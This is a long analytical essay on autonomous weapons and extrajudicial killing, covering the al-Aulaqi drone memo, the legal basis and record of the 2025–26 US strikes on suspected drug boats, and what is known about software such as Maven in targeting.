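In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a failure of human judgment during a firefight in the mountains of Khost in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for twenty hours and had already taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

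He accepts that AI might have prevented the mistake by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But in close ground combat he would still have a person decide whether to kill, because "AI computes; it does not judge." A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to work out which from context and behaviour.

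A defender of autonomy could answer that Ramos had experienced troops, good communications and air support, and still got it wrong. Exhausted men who expected an enemy thought they saw one, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. A robot at the front of the patrol could have waited for someone to shoot at it, and a hard rule could have blocked fire towards any position where Rangers might be. But a machine that received the same intercepts and mistaken reports might have made the same mistake faster. One firefight cannot show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. It supports Ramos's proposal for a machine that warns and a person who decides at least as well as it supports a machine that fires by itself.

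His concession about the ocean also has limits, because open water makes a boat easier to find but does not show who is aboard or what they are doing.

### Robot sentries and deterrence in Korea

Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, argued that a gun guarding the border with North Korea could make war less likely, although critics often warn that autonomous weapons will make war easier to wage and therefore more common. Leaders start wars when they expect to gain from them, and a stronger defence makes them less likely to expect that. Human sentries get tired and frightened. If operators had to approve every shot, waves of attackers at several points could overwhelm them, and Seoul is only 35 miles from the border. A gun that fires unless someone stops it would give an invader less hope of breaking through. The South Korean gun's manufacturer denies that it can fire by itself.

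Velez-Green's argument relied on strict limits. The gun would stay in one place, have a short range, and operate in a zone so heavily fortified that soldiers could reasonably presume anyone inside it to be a combatant. He admitted that a supervisor would probably intervene too late to save the first innocent person it shot.

The deterrence argument is plausible for a fixed gun facing an army. But an autonomous mode deters only if the other side believes it exists, and Velez-Green thought that neither South Korea nor the manufacturer could admit to such a mode if it existed. Deterrence also does not make a particular shot lawful. A defector who walks into the zone is not an invader, and the general benefit of preventing a war does not justify killing him.

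### Without a war

Most of this case assumes an armed conflict. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) calls the laws of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for these weapons. A later US submission noted that the Geneva expert group focuses on the same law. Velez-Green considered a setting outside armed conflict only briefly, writing that a gun that fired unless stopped would "surely do more harm than good" on the US–Mexican border, where most people who cross illegally pose no military threat.

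The argument about decisions made in advance is much weaker under law-enforcement rules, which require an individual assessment. Planning still matters, as the *McCann* case showed, but a careful plan does not replace the judgment about the person being targeted.

Arkin's point about self-protection is stronger here, but it counts against shooting. If suspected smugglers fire at a coastguard drone with nobody aboard, they endanger only equipment. The drone may follow them, film them and call for a cutter, but self-defence does not justify firing back. If they fire at a boarding party, someone may have to shoot to save the officers, and a drone overhead might be the best means of doing so. That justification ends when the danger does, even though the boat "has fired". A coastguard that took Arkin's reasoning seriously would use robots mainly to search, warn and absorb gunfire, and very rarely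 to kill.

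## The view that legal authority matters more than who or what fires

On this view, a killing is a summary execution because the state had no right to kill that person, and it matters much less whether a human or a machine fired. A soldier who shoots a bound prisoner on his commander's orders carries out a summary execution, even though two people thought about the killing and decided on it. In a war, a warship's automatic gun may shoot down an attacking bomber before anyone aboard the ship can react, but few lawyers would call the bomber crew's deaths executions.

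Most of the legal debate over the US boat strikes assumes that legal authority matters more than who or what fires. In *Killing Spree*, a study for the human rights organisation WOLA, Isacson and Walsh (2026) report that US forces appear to have used both armed drones and crewed gunships, and they call all the deaths extrajudicial executions. Schmitt, who defends autonomous weapons in war, denies that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug traffickers, according to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*.

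If legal authority matters most, someone has to decide whether the state has it, and on what evidence. Americans argued about this fifteen years before the boat strikes, in the case of a man whom officials had identified by name.

### Due process without a judge

Anwar al-Aulaqi was a US citizen and Muslim cleric living in Yemen. US officials believed he was a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there and was planning attacks on Americans. In July 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, concluded in a secret memo that the military and the CIA could lawfully kill him. A US drone strike killed him in September 2011. The memo became public only in June 2014, when an appeals court released it after a lawsuit (Kaufman, 2014, *Five Takeaways from the Newly Released Drone Memo*).

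The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's life without due process of law, and the Department's lawyers accepted that this probably protected al-Aulaqi even in Yemen. To work out what process the government owed him, they used a balancing test that the Supreme Court had developed in a case about disability benefits. The test weighs what the person stands to lose against the government's interests, including the burden of providing more procedure. The lawyers concluded that al-Aulaqi was owed nothing further under these conditions:

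- his activities posed a "continued and imminent threat of violence or death" to Americans;
- the most senior intelligence officials had reviewed the facts;
- capturing him was infeasible;
- the agencies kept checking whether that had changed.

The lawyers used "imminent" in an unusual sense, since they acknowledged that the government did not know precisely when any attack would come. Heyns considered a threat immediate only if it was seconds away.

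Eric Holder, then attorney general, defended this reasoning in a speech to law students in March 2012. "Due process and judicial process are not one and the same," he said, according to the ABA Journal. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had sued to prevent the killing, objected in *In Targeted Killing Speech, Holder Mischaracterizes Debate Over Judicial Review* that Holder's position let the executive alone decide whether it had given a citizen due process.

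Holder was right that due process does not always require a court. A government agency can often withdraw a benefit or a licence after a hearing before its own officials, but al-Aulaqi had no hearing at all. *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), a precedent the memo relied on, also counts against it. In that case, the Supreme Court's leading opinion applied the balancing test to a citizen whom US forces were detaining as an enemy fighter, and concluded that the government had to tell him the factual basis for his detention and let him contest it before a neutral decision-maker. The opinion did not require this at the moment of capture on a battlefield, and a strike can be just as urgent. But more than a year passed between the memo and al-Aulaqi's death, enough time for someone outside the executive to examine the evidence.

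No court decided whether the killing was lawful. Al-Aulaqi's father sued while his son was alive, and Judge John Bates dismissed the case in December 2010. Bates held that the father could not assert his son's rights, and that some decisions to kill a citizen abroad are "judicially unreviewable". The ACLU's *Court Dismisses Targeted Killing Case On Procedural Grounds Without Addressing Merits* records that he acknowledged the "somewhat unsettling nature" of that conclusion. Al-Aulaqi knew from press reports that he was a target and might have surrendered, but Opinio Juris' *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010) pointed out that other Americans on a target list would not know they were on it, and that the ruling gave the government a reason not to tell them.

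Relatives later sued officials for damages over the deaths of al-Aulaqi and two other US citizens, one of them his teenage son. According to Midpage's summary of *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta*, the court accepted that it could hear the claim but held that the law did not provide damages for it.

### The Israeli Supreme Court's conditions

Israel's Supreme Court agreed to rule on the army's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza, which human rights groups challenged in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006). The government argued that judges should not decide the matter. Aharon Barak, the Court's recently retired president, wrote in the main opinion that the limits on killing are a legal question. The Court held that some such killings are lawful and others are not.

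Barak treated the fighting as an armed conflict and the militants as civilians who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in it. He set conditions for each killing. The army must have well-founded and carefully verified information about who the person is and what he has done. It may not kill him if it can arrest, question and try him without too great a risk to its soldiers. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After the attack, someone independent must investigate what happened and whether the army identified the right person, and the state may have to compensate innocent victims.

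The arrest condition brings part of the law-enforcement rules into armed conflict. Barak thought arrest might be especially practical in occupied territory, where the army is in control. The US lawyers cited this passage in the al-Aulaqi memo, but mainly for the point that arrest is not always possible. Their conditions did not include an independent investigation afterwards.

The main weakness of Barak's conditions is that the army applies most of them itself, and no judge sees the evidence before the target is dead. But they do show what a state would have to do to support its claim to legal authority. An operation could meet them even if a machine fired the shot, provided people had already verified the target's identity and ruled out arrest.

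### The legal case for the boat strikes

In July 2025 President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that his administration had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug boats. According to *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the legal opinion behind the strikes, Hegseth's order reportedly does not require the military to identify any individual before an attack. The Office of Legal Counsel issued the legal opinion on 5 September, three days after the first strike.

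The opinion is still secret. In September 2026 Engelmayer found that the government was treating it as "working law" and so could not withhold it under the usual protection for legal advice and internal deliberation. He has since received a copy to read in private. Kalmbacher (2026) reported in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* that the two sides were still arguing in late November about a separate privilege for presidential communications. The strikes have continued, and one killed six people on 30 November, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026).

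Outsiders know the reasoning only from people who described it to reporters, whose accounts Isacson and Walsh have collected. The government's lawyers argue that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict, meaning one in which at least one side is not a state. They count 24 designated organisations as the enemy, and that list is also secret. They say these groups sell drugs to pay for violence against Americans and allied governments, which makes the cocaine a military target and the people aboard either enemy casualties or collateral damage. Under this argument, service members who carry out the strikes have the immunity of soldiers in battle.

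If there is an armed conflict, the administration's position is much less extreme than it sounds, because an army at war may attack enemy fighters on sight and sink the boats that supply them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June 2026 that a legal officer has to determine whether each strike is lawful (Deslandes, 2026, *US presidency*). That review would be a useful safeguard in a real war.

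But it cannot establish that there is a war. Isacson and Walsh describe a February 2025 executive order that made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees. They also report that the top lawyer at the military command responsible for the region raised concerns before the strikes began, and more senior officials overruled him. A legal officer can therefore check whether a boat meets the targeting criteria but has little room to question whether those criteria are lawful.

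### Whether there is an armed conflict

A government cannot create an armed conflict by declaring one. The usual test comes from the 1995 *Tadić* decision, in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups. Courts have since read this as requiring both sufficiently intense violence and a sufficiently organised group.

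To judge intensity, courts look at how often the sides clash and for how long, what weapons they use, how many people die or flee, and whether the government has to send soldiers because the police cannot cope. Riots, banditry and isolated attacks are not enough. Drug overdoses are not armed violence, though US officials have partly justified the strikes by the harm that addiction does in the United States. Isacson and Walsh argue that traffickers have not fought the United States in any sustained way, because that would destroy their business.

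The campaign has been long and deadly, but the violence has come from the American side. If a state could count its own missile strikes towards the test, it could create its own authority to kill by carrying out more of them. Even then, it would have had no strikes to count before the first one.

Organisation means that a group has a command structure, can plan operations and can discipline its members. Some drug-trafficking groups probably qualify. Isacson and Walsh accept that drug money may pay for political violence by Colombian guerrillas such as the ELN, as the administration claims, but they do not think this is true of cartels and gangs with no political agenda. The United States would have to meet both tests for each group separately, and nobody outside the government can check this for 24 groups whose names are secret.

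Even in a real war with one of these groups, a smuggler would not be a lawful target unless he was one of its fighters or was taking a direct part in hostilities. In December 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel wrote a separate opinion, since published, on the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Isacson and Walsh, the lawyers asserted in that opinion that the United States may kill civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities" such as drug trafficking. The US government has long claimed a right to destroy property that sustains an enemy's war effort, such as oil, although many other states disagree, and killing the people who carry such property goes considerably further. Barak thought that someone who drives ammunition to the fighting takes a direct part in hostilities, but someone who gives militants money does not.

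Senator Tim Kaine disclosed in June 2026 that the presence of drugs on a boat is not one of the military's three targeting criteria, which is a problem for the claim that the cocaine is the real target.

Without an armed conflict, law-enforcement rules apply, and the administration has not tried to justify the strikes under them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in October 2025 that nobody on the boats appeared to pose an imminent threat to anyone's life. Human Rights Watch explains that designating a group as terrorist lets the United States freeze its assets or refuse visas, but does not make its members lawful targets. The organisation also avoids calling the strikes "war crimes", because using the term would mean accepting the government's claim that there is a war.

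Many of the critics used to work for the US government. Three former State and Defense Department lawyers called the killings "unjustified summary executions". Even John Yoo, who wrote the legal memos behind the Bush administration's brutal interrogations, has said there must be a line between crime and war. Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress could use the annual defence bill to stop the campaign.

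On the public evidence, the critics are right. The secret opinion may contain facts about particular groups, but those facts would need to show fighting between the groups and the United States on a scale that would be hard to keep secret.

Barak's conditions are a useful comparison even for someone who accepts the administration's claim, because he wrote them for an armed conflict.

| Barak's condition | Al-Aulaqi | Boat strikes |
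|---|---|---|
| Verified information about the person | Senior officials reviewed the evidence against a named man | The order reportedly does not require the military to identify anyone aboard |
| Arrest where possible | Officials judged that they could not capture him in Yemen | US forces had stopped such boats and arrested their crews for decades |
| Proportionate harm to bystanders | The strike killed another US citizen, whom officials said they had not targeted | The government's lawyers reportedly class any civilians aboard as collateral damage |
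| Independent investigation afterwards | Not among the memo's conditions | Human Rights Watch found none by December 2025; the Pentagon's own inspector general announced an evaluation in May 2026 |

By this measure, the boat strikes have a weaker claim to due process than the killing of al-Aulaqi, which was itself hard to defend. US forces have rescued three survivors of the strikes and sent them to other countries, and none has faced charges. Adam Smith, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, recalled telling military briefers that they seemed to need less evidence to kill a person than to hold him.

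### Survivors in the water

In the first attack, on 2 September 2025, US forces fired again 41 minutes after hitting the boat and killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. This was unlawful whether or not there is an armed conflict.

In peacetime, treaties and customary law require ships to help anyone in danger at sea, and US Navy regulations put the same duty on commanding officers. Just Security cites the captain of the USS *Dubuque*, whom the Navy court-martialled after he gave too little help to 80 Vietnamese refugees adrift in 1988. Law-enforcement rules also gave no grounds for killing two unarmed men on a capsized hull, because they threatened nobody.

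Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions sets the minimum rules for armed conflict with a non-state group. It protects people who are out of the fighting because of sickness, wounds, detention "or any other cause", which includes shipwreck. Even the lawyers who justified killing al-Aulaqi accepted that members of an armed group regain protection once they are out of combat. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* calls attacks on such helpless people "dishonorable and inhumane".

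Shipwrecked people can lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or, under a later treaty, if they try to escape. Members of Congress who watched the video said the men were waving their arms. The Red Cross commentary on the Second Geneva Convention is especially strict about small boats. It argues that attackers must notice when someone stops fighting, because they have so few people to watch.

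Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered the follow-up strike, reportedly said that the wreck was still afloat and held cocaine. Just Security replies that even if the cocaine was a lawful target, sinking an immobile wreck did not justify killing two men, and that US forces could have dropped them a raft first. Bradley also said that the survivors might have floated to safety and gone back to trafficking. That argument would remove protection from every shipwrecked sailor, since any of them might be rescued and fight again. In the *Peleus* case, a court after the Second World War rejected a similar defence from a German submarine commander, who had claimed that survivors were legitimate targets because they might signal to others.

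The follow-up strike is strong evidence for the view that authority matters most, because human control did not make the killing lawful. A senior officer gave the order, had 41 minutes to think, and reportedly consulted his command's top lawyer.

### Scale and secrecy

But this view is a way of judging individual killings, and automation could affect how many there are. Senior officials spent months on the case of al-Aulaqi. Verifying who someone is, considering an arrest and investigating a death all take people's time for each target. Machines make it easier to find and attack boats but do little to reduce the time these safeguards take. A government that wants hundreds of strikes therefore has a strong reason to skip the safeguards.

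Remote weapons have already helped the administration avoid one check on its use of force. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends US forces into "hostilities" must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. The administration told Congress that the boat strikes are not hostilities, and an official explained that the word applies when US service members are in harm's way. The government justifies the killings by claiming to be at war, while denying that they are hostilities Congress might have to authorise. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, objected that this would exempt any strike with a drone or other long-range weapon on people who cannot shoot back. Strikes by a crewed aircraft out of range would also be exempt, so the administration's argument does not depend on autonomy. But the more a military relies on uncrewed weapons,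 the more of its lethal strikes could continue without a vote in Congress.

Automation might also make unlawful killings easier to hide. The public learned about the follow-up strike because officials talked to reporters, and a weapon that fired by itself would leave fewer people who could talk. But a machine can record what its sensors detected and why it fired, which could be better evidence than an officer's memory if a court could obtain it. Automation has so far contributed little to the secrecy around the boat strikes. The administration publishes videos of the explosions, but officials keep the legal opinion, the list of enemies and even the mission statement classified.

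For these reasons, the objection about scale is more convincing than the one about secrecy. Scale and secrecy don't change whether a particular killing was lawful, but they do affect whether anyone can stop the next one. In late 2025, resolutions to end the boat strikes failed 48 to 51 in the Senate and 210 to 216 in the House.

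## Killings at sea: what people and machines did in the boat strikes

By 5 December 2026, US forces had killed at least 248 people in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Officials announce the attacks and publish videos of them, but keep secret how they find and choose the boats. The public record therefore contains much more about the role of people in these killings than about the role of software.

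### Fifteen months of strikes

The military began sending extra ships, aircraft and troops to the Caribbean in August 2025. On 2 September it hit a boat between Venezuela and Tobago that President Trump said was carrying members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. All 11 people aboard died, two of them in a follow-up strike ordered by Admiral Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command. The video Trump published did not show the follow-up strike. PBS reports that Hegseth refused in December to release the unedited footage to the public. The next day Congress approved a defence bill that would withhold a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget unless lawmakers received the footage.

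October 2025 was the deadliest month. WOLA's running tally (2025) lists 11 attacks and 45 deaths, including 15 deaths on 27 October. The first attack in the Pacific came on 21 October, and most later attacks have been there too. On 13 November, Hegseth named the campaign Operation Southern Spear. By the end of the year, it had killed 123 people.

Eight of those 123 had jumped overboard. On 30 December, US forces attacked three boats in the Pacific. US Southern Command (SOUTHCOM), which runs American military operations in Central and South America and the Caribbean, at first announced three deaths and an unspecified number of survivors. The Coast Guard later called off its search, and SOUTHCOM added the eight to the toll after reporters asked questions, according to The Intercept (2025). Isacson and Walsh cite The Intercept's finding that almost two days passed before a Coast Guard plane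 headed for the site.

The pace has varied widely since then. WOLA records one attack in January 2026, the month US forces seized Maduro, and eight each in February and April. By late April the military had quietly based more attack aircraft and armed Reaper drones in El Salvador and Puerto Rico, so it no longer had to move them between the two seas. There were no reported strikes in July, after earthquakes in Venezuela. An unnamed official blamed bad weather for an earlier lull, but the military has not explained the pattern. The campaign had cost about $821 million by the end of June, according to *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress by the Lead Inspector General.

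A strike on 19 September 2026 killed four people. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Destroys 70th Suspected Drug Boat* counted it as the 70th publicised use of lethal force against a suspected drug boat in the region. A strike on 30 November killed six people and was the first the military had disclosed in more than a month. On 5 December, a strike in the Caribbean killed two people, bringing the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

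The announcements used to name the official who gave the order. WOLA attributes 19 of the attacks up to 30 November to Trump, 14 to Hegseth and 32 to General Francis Donovan, who took over SOUTHCOM early in 2026. The remaining five, which killed 22 people, took place "under the direction of U.S. Southern Command" and appear to be the five attacks since the beginning of September. An officer presumably approved each of these, but the announcements did not name one.

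### Why the counts differ

News outlets and WOLA count the boat strikes differently. The strike that The Maritime Executive called the 70th is the 67th attack on WOLA's list. WOLA counts a strike on several boats at once as one attack, so by 30 November it had recorded 70 attacks on 74 boats. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) called that day's strike the 73rd disclosed attack. CNN had already counted 75 destroyed vessels in early September, including five refuelling boats that US forces sank after removing the crews.

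Counting videos gives a different number from counting boats. Isacson and Walsh found that officials had posted 63 videos by mid-July, when US forces had hit 67 boats. A video can show more than one boat, and it can leave out a second strike, as the first video did.

The death tolls differ mainly in whether they count people who survived an explosion and then disappeared. WOLA's figure of 249 on 30 November includes 23 of them. The Associated Press (AP) counted at least 246 on the same day, so it must also treat most of the missing as dead. First reports can be far too low because they leave these people out. In June, AP's *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026) reported the two deaths that officials had announced. Nobody recovered the six survivors, and WOLA now lists eight deaths from that strike. Adding the two people killed on 5 December would bring WOLA's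 tally to 251.

All these counts depend on what the government chooses to announce. SOUTHCOM told the inspector general that it could not provide a full accounting of its strikes for publication, so even the official oversight report relies on public statements. That report counts 19 boats and 56 deaths between April and June, while WOLA counts 58 deaths. The close agreement shows that researchers have recorded the announcements carefully, but it doesn't rule out unannounced strikes.

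The totals also don't show who the victims were or whether they were trafficking drugs, as *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* (2026), published by StoptheDrugWar.org, warns. SOUTHCOM calls the dead "narco-terrorists" but does not name them. By contrast, a US airstrike on land in June, part of a separate operation with Venezuelan government forces, targeted and killed a specific man whose name is public, the leader of Tren de Aragua.

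### One strike, step by step

The strike of 19 September 2026 is a useful example because its video shows some details of the boat. The table distinguishes between what officials or footage have documented, what outsiders can only infer, and what the government keeps secret.

| Step | Documented | Inferred | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Only groups on the government's list are subject to these strikes | SOUTHCOM linked the boat to one of them | The full list, and which group it was |
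| Detection | Patrol aircraft support the operation; intelligence agencies watch smuggling routes | An aircraft followed the boat before the attack | Which sensors and software found it |
| Classification and identification | SOUTHCOM's claims about the route and "confirmed intelligence" | The route counted as evidence against the boat | The intelligence, and what SOUTHCOM knew about the crew |
| Decision | SOUTHCOM directed the strike | An officer approved it | Who approved it, and on what grounds |
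| Firing | An airstrike destroyed the boat | A drone or crewed aircraft fired a guided weapon | The aircraft and the weapon |
| Assessment | Four people died; a second explosion followed the first | Fuel may have caused the second explosion | How SOUTHCOM measures success |

The process starts when the government designates a group as a terrorist organisation, before anyone has seen a boat. SOUTHCOM has told the inspector general that a designation allows it to attack the group's "members, affiliates, and vessels" in international waters. The Intercept (2026) reports that the list of groups is attached to the secret legal opinion discussed above. Task & Purpose reported that in May 2026 SOUTHCOM was still announcing that its targets were boats operated by designated organisations. But the full text of SOUTHCOM's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, September 9, 2026* (2026) is three sentences long and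 mentions no designated group. The announcement ten days later began in the same way.

Next, the military has to find the boat. Since August 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency has shifted its work in the region, including the study of trafficking routes and networks, towards the operation. A squadron of P-8 patrol aircraft supported the campaign in the spring. SOUTHCOM had these resources available, but nobody has disclosed which of them detected this boat.

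SOUTHCOM classified the target as a "go-fast vessel". The Maritime Executive noted that the video showed a boat with a canopy or a cluttered upper deck, moving at moderate speed, unlike most of the stripped-down boats that smugglers use. This is a reason to question whether the label fits the boat in the video. It does not show that SOUTHCOM was wrong about the crew, because smugglers can use slower boats too.

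SOUTHCOM publicly identified the boat as a target by claiming that it was on "established narco-trafficking routes" and that "confirmed intelligence" showed its involvement. Other people also use those routes, and the intelligence could be strong or weak evidence, depending on what it was. Donovan told Congress in March 2026 that the military considers both what a boat is doing and whether the people on board belong to a designated group. But Hegseth's order reportedly does not require anyone to establish who those people are, so the military may not be assessing them individually.

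Someone then approved the strike. A SOUTHCOM spokesperson has described targeting decisions as "deliberate" and "vetted through established joint review processes". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* lists the six phases of the process: the commander's intent, development of the target, analysis, the decision to strike, planning and execution, and assessment. The inspector general is evaluating whether the military followed these phases, but an officer can complete all six and still kill someone the law protects.

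The government also keeps the aircraft and munitions secret, so analysts work from the videos. They have recognised footage from the infrared cameras on Reaper drones, and the likely weapons include Hellfire and Griffin missiles. Isacson and Walsh add that crewed AC-130J gunships have probably taken part. A laser-guided missile follows a spot of laser light, which an aircraft's crew normally keeps on the target. If the analysts are right about the weapons, people were probably aiming them, but this is an inference about the campaign as a whole. Task & Purpose could not tell what had destroyed the boat in one of the May strikes.

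The video of 19 September ends with a large second explosion. Burning fuel could cause one whether or not the boat carried drugs, and the strike destroyed most of the evidence that might have shown whether it did. The people aboard could also be witnesses, but few survive. Of the first 224 people aboard the boats, 28 survived the initial attack, and US forces rescued three. The Coast Guard had searched after ten strikes by the end of June 2026. One search recovered a survivor and two bodies, and the other nine found nobody.

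### What is known about the use of AI

Maven, Palantir's decision-support software, is the system most likely to have played a part. It began as a way to scan drone footage, because people who watched it for hours missed things. It now combines drone, satellite and radar data on one display. Its object-detection software can search hundreds of kilometres of imagery for possible targets. Once an operator has a target, Maven suggests combinations of aircraft and weapon, and the operator picks one.

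*Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI to blow up* (theiceman), an article in the newsletter The After-Action Report, documents SOUTHCOM's link to Maven. Palantir's product sheet lists the command among Maven's users, and a contractor advertised for a Maven specialist to work at SOUTHCOM's headquarters in Florida. In May 2026, the command asked Congress for another $3 million to expand its use of the system.

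Maven has also helped to find smugglers before. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which manages Maven, credited the system with helping to detect, classify and intercept "more than three dozen vessels", according to a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson that the article quotes. The official said the agency could classify a vessel three times faster than a human analyst. Cameron Stanley, a former SOUTHCOM adviser who is now the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Manson that the command had used Maven to identify a drug boat, which US forces or their partners then boarded in an arrest operation.

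It is unknown whether Maven selected any of the boats that US forces destroyed. SOUTHCOM refused to answer the newsletter's question, calling its targeting tools "non-disclosable" for reasons of operational security. A source familiar with the strikes said Special Operations Command was adamant that it had not used Maven in them. That denial is second-hand, comes from an anonymous source, and covers only one of the commands involved, so SOUTHCOM could still have used Maven to find boats.

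theiceman finds the Pentagon's silence telling. It is weak evidence, since SOUTHCOM also refuses to disclose its mission statement, its aircraft and the way it chooses between a strike and a boarding. The newsletter also quotes Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer for military and intelligence whistleblowers, who thinks that the speed and regularity of the attacks point to AI. But 70 attacks in 15 months is only about one a week, which human analysts could manage. In the war with Iran, by comparison, Stanley said the military used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. Radack's other argument is better. Finding small, fast boats across a vast area of sea is the sort of work Maven does well, and SOUTHCOM already had the system and had used it for that purpose. It is therefore plausible, perhaps likely, that Maven helped to find some of the boats.

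Donovan made the most direct official statement at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked him to commit to not using AI in a decision to use lethal force. He answered by describing the previous night's targeting process: "There were only humans involved. The data was helping us make decisions." He offered to show her in a closed session how "young Americans make really hard decisions".

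Donovan was apparently talking about a 19 March attack on a low-lying smuggling vessel. SOUTHCOM announced three survivors, but Costa Rican authorities later reported two dead and one seriously injured. If Donovan's account is accurate, people decided to fire that night. He did not specify in his second sentence where the data came from, and a program that detects and ranks boats also produces data that helps people decide. His quoted reply covers only that night and does not include the commitment Gillibrand wanted.

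Palantir has said something similar about Maven in general. Louis Mosley, who runs its British and European business, told the BBC in April 2026 that "there's always a human in the loop", and added, "That's the current set-up." He was describing how the Pentagon has configured the software, and the Pentagon could change that.

No public evidence shows that a machine decided to fire in any of the boat strikes, and the available evidence suggests that people did. Officials said they ordered 65 of the first 70 attacks, Donovan described people choosing a target, and the weapons that analysts have identified normally need a crew. These deaths therefore do not meet the test for a summary execution by a machine, whatever the legal liability of the people who ordered them. At most, the public evidence supports a suspicion that software helped those people find their victims.

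### Two commands for autonomous warfare

SOUTHCOM intends to use more autonomous systems. On 21 April, SOUTHCOM (2026) announced that Donovan had ordered the creation of a SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command, which will use "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned" systems. Its tasks include disrupting "narcoterrorist and cartel networks" and responding to natural disasters. Donovan called the region "an ideal setting in which to innovate", partly because of its varied terrain and conditions. In March he had told Congress that he wanted autonomous systems and teams of people and machines "to greatly increase lethality".

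The name is a poor guide to who will decide to fire, because unmanned aircraft may still have remote pilots and an autonomous boat may carry only cameras. The command also did not fully exist when it was announced, and still had to find staff and equipment. The announcement is not evidence that autonomous weapons have attacked anyone at sea. But it puts SOUTHCOM in charge of introducing autonomy in a region where it is already killing people, and lists the groups behind those killings as one of the command's purposes.

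The second command would cover the whole US military. Hegseth announced plans for it on 30 September 2026, and a team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. Vincent obtained the team's memo of 30 November, which sets these deadlines:

- consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December 2026;
- nominate a commander by 7 January 2027;
- reach "initial operational capability", meaning that the command can begin some of its work, by 1 October 2027.

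A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. If no legislation comes, according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation could let the team start some of the work without a vote, but it could not by itself create everything Hegseth has proposed. The plan is mainly about buying and using large numbers of cheap drones under one headquarters. How much autonomy each drone is allowed is a separate matter, which depends on the policies and orders that apply to it.

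### Ship defences that fire by themselves

For decades, navies have used weapons that can fire without a person's approval. The best-known American example is Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode, the radar detects an approaching object, a computer uses the object's speed and course to determine whether it is a threat, and the gun fires if it is. The crew chooses when to turn this mode on and can stop the gun, but nobody has to approve each target.

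Phalanx can still fire at the wrong target. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, the USS *Jarrett*, fired at the cloud, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*.

Navies accept this risk because a missile has no crew and could kill many sailors within seconds. A suspected drug boat has people aboard, usually threatens nobody nearby, and may take hours to reach land, which leaves time to send a ship. Phalanx is therefore a poor precedent for letting a drone attack smugglers, even though it shows that the engineering is old.

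The Navy has also adapted the gun for use against small boats, adding a thermal camera that lets operators identify a boat before they fire. A small boat approaching a warship may be about to attack, or its crew may be lost, and speed and course alone do not always show which.

### Boarding a suspected drug boat

The US Coast Guard has spent decades stopping the same kinds of boats in the same waters. Much of its intelligence comes from a task force in Key West, Florida, where American agencies work with officers from 19 other countries. When a patrol catches up with a suspect boat, it orders the boat to stop. If the boat keeps going, the patrol may fire warning shots, and a sharpshooter in a helicopter can then disable the engines. Officers board the boat, seize any drugs as evidence and arrest the crew, who may provide intelligence about the people they work for.

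Two retired officers, one of whom commanded Coast Guard operations in the Caribbean, wrote in November 2025 that US forces had stopped more than 1,000 vessels this way "without deliberate loss of life". Isacson and Walsh, who quote them, note that these operations continue alongside the strikes. The inspector general's figures for April to June 2026 allow a rough comparison of the two.

| April–June 2026 | Coast Guard boardings | Military strikes |
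|---|---|---|
| Operations | 25 interdictions | At least 19 boats struck |
| People | 45 detained | An estimated 56 killed or presumed dead |
| Drugs | Nearly 21 tons of cocaine seized | No public accounting of drugs destroyed |

The boats in the two columns may have differed in ways that mattered, such as their distance from the nearest ship. SOUTHCOM told the inspector general that it could not publicly explain how it chooses between a strike and a boarding. Still, the figures show that boarding remained possible during the campaign, and on a similar scale, which makes it hard to argue that the military had to kill people to stop drug boats.

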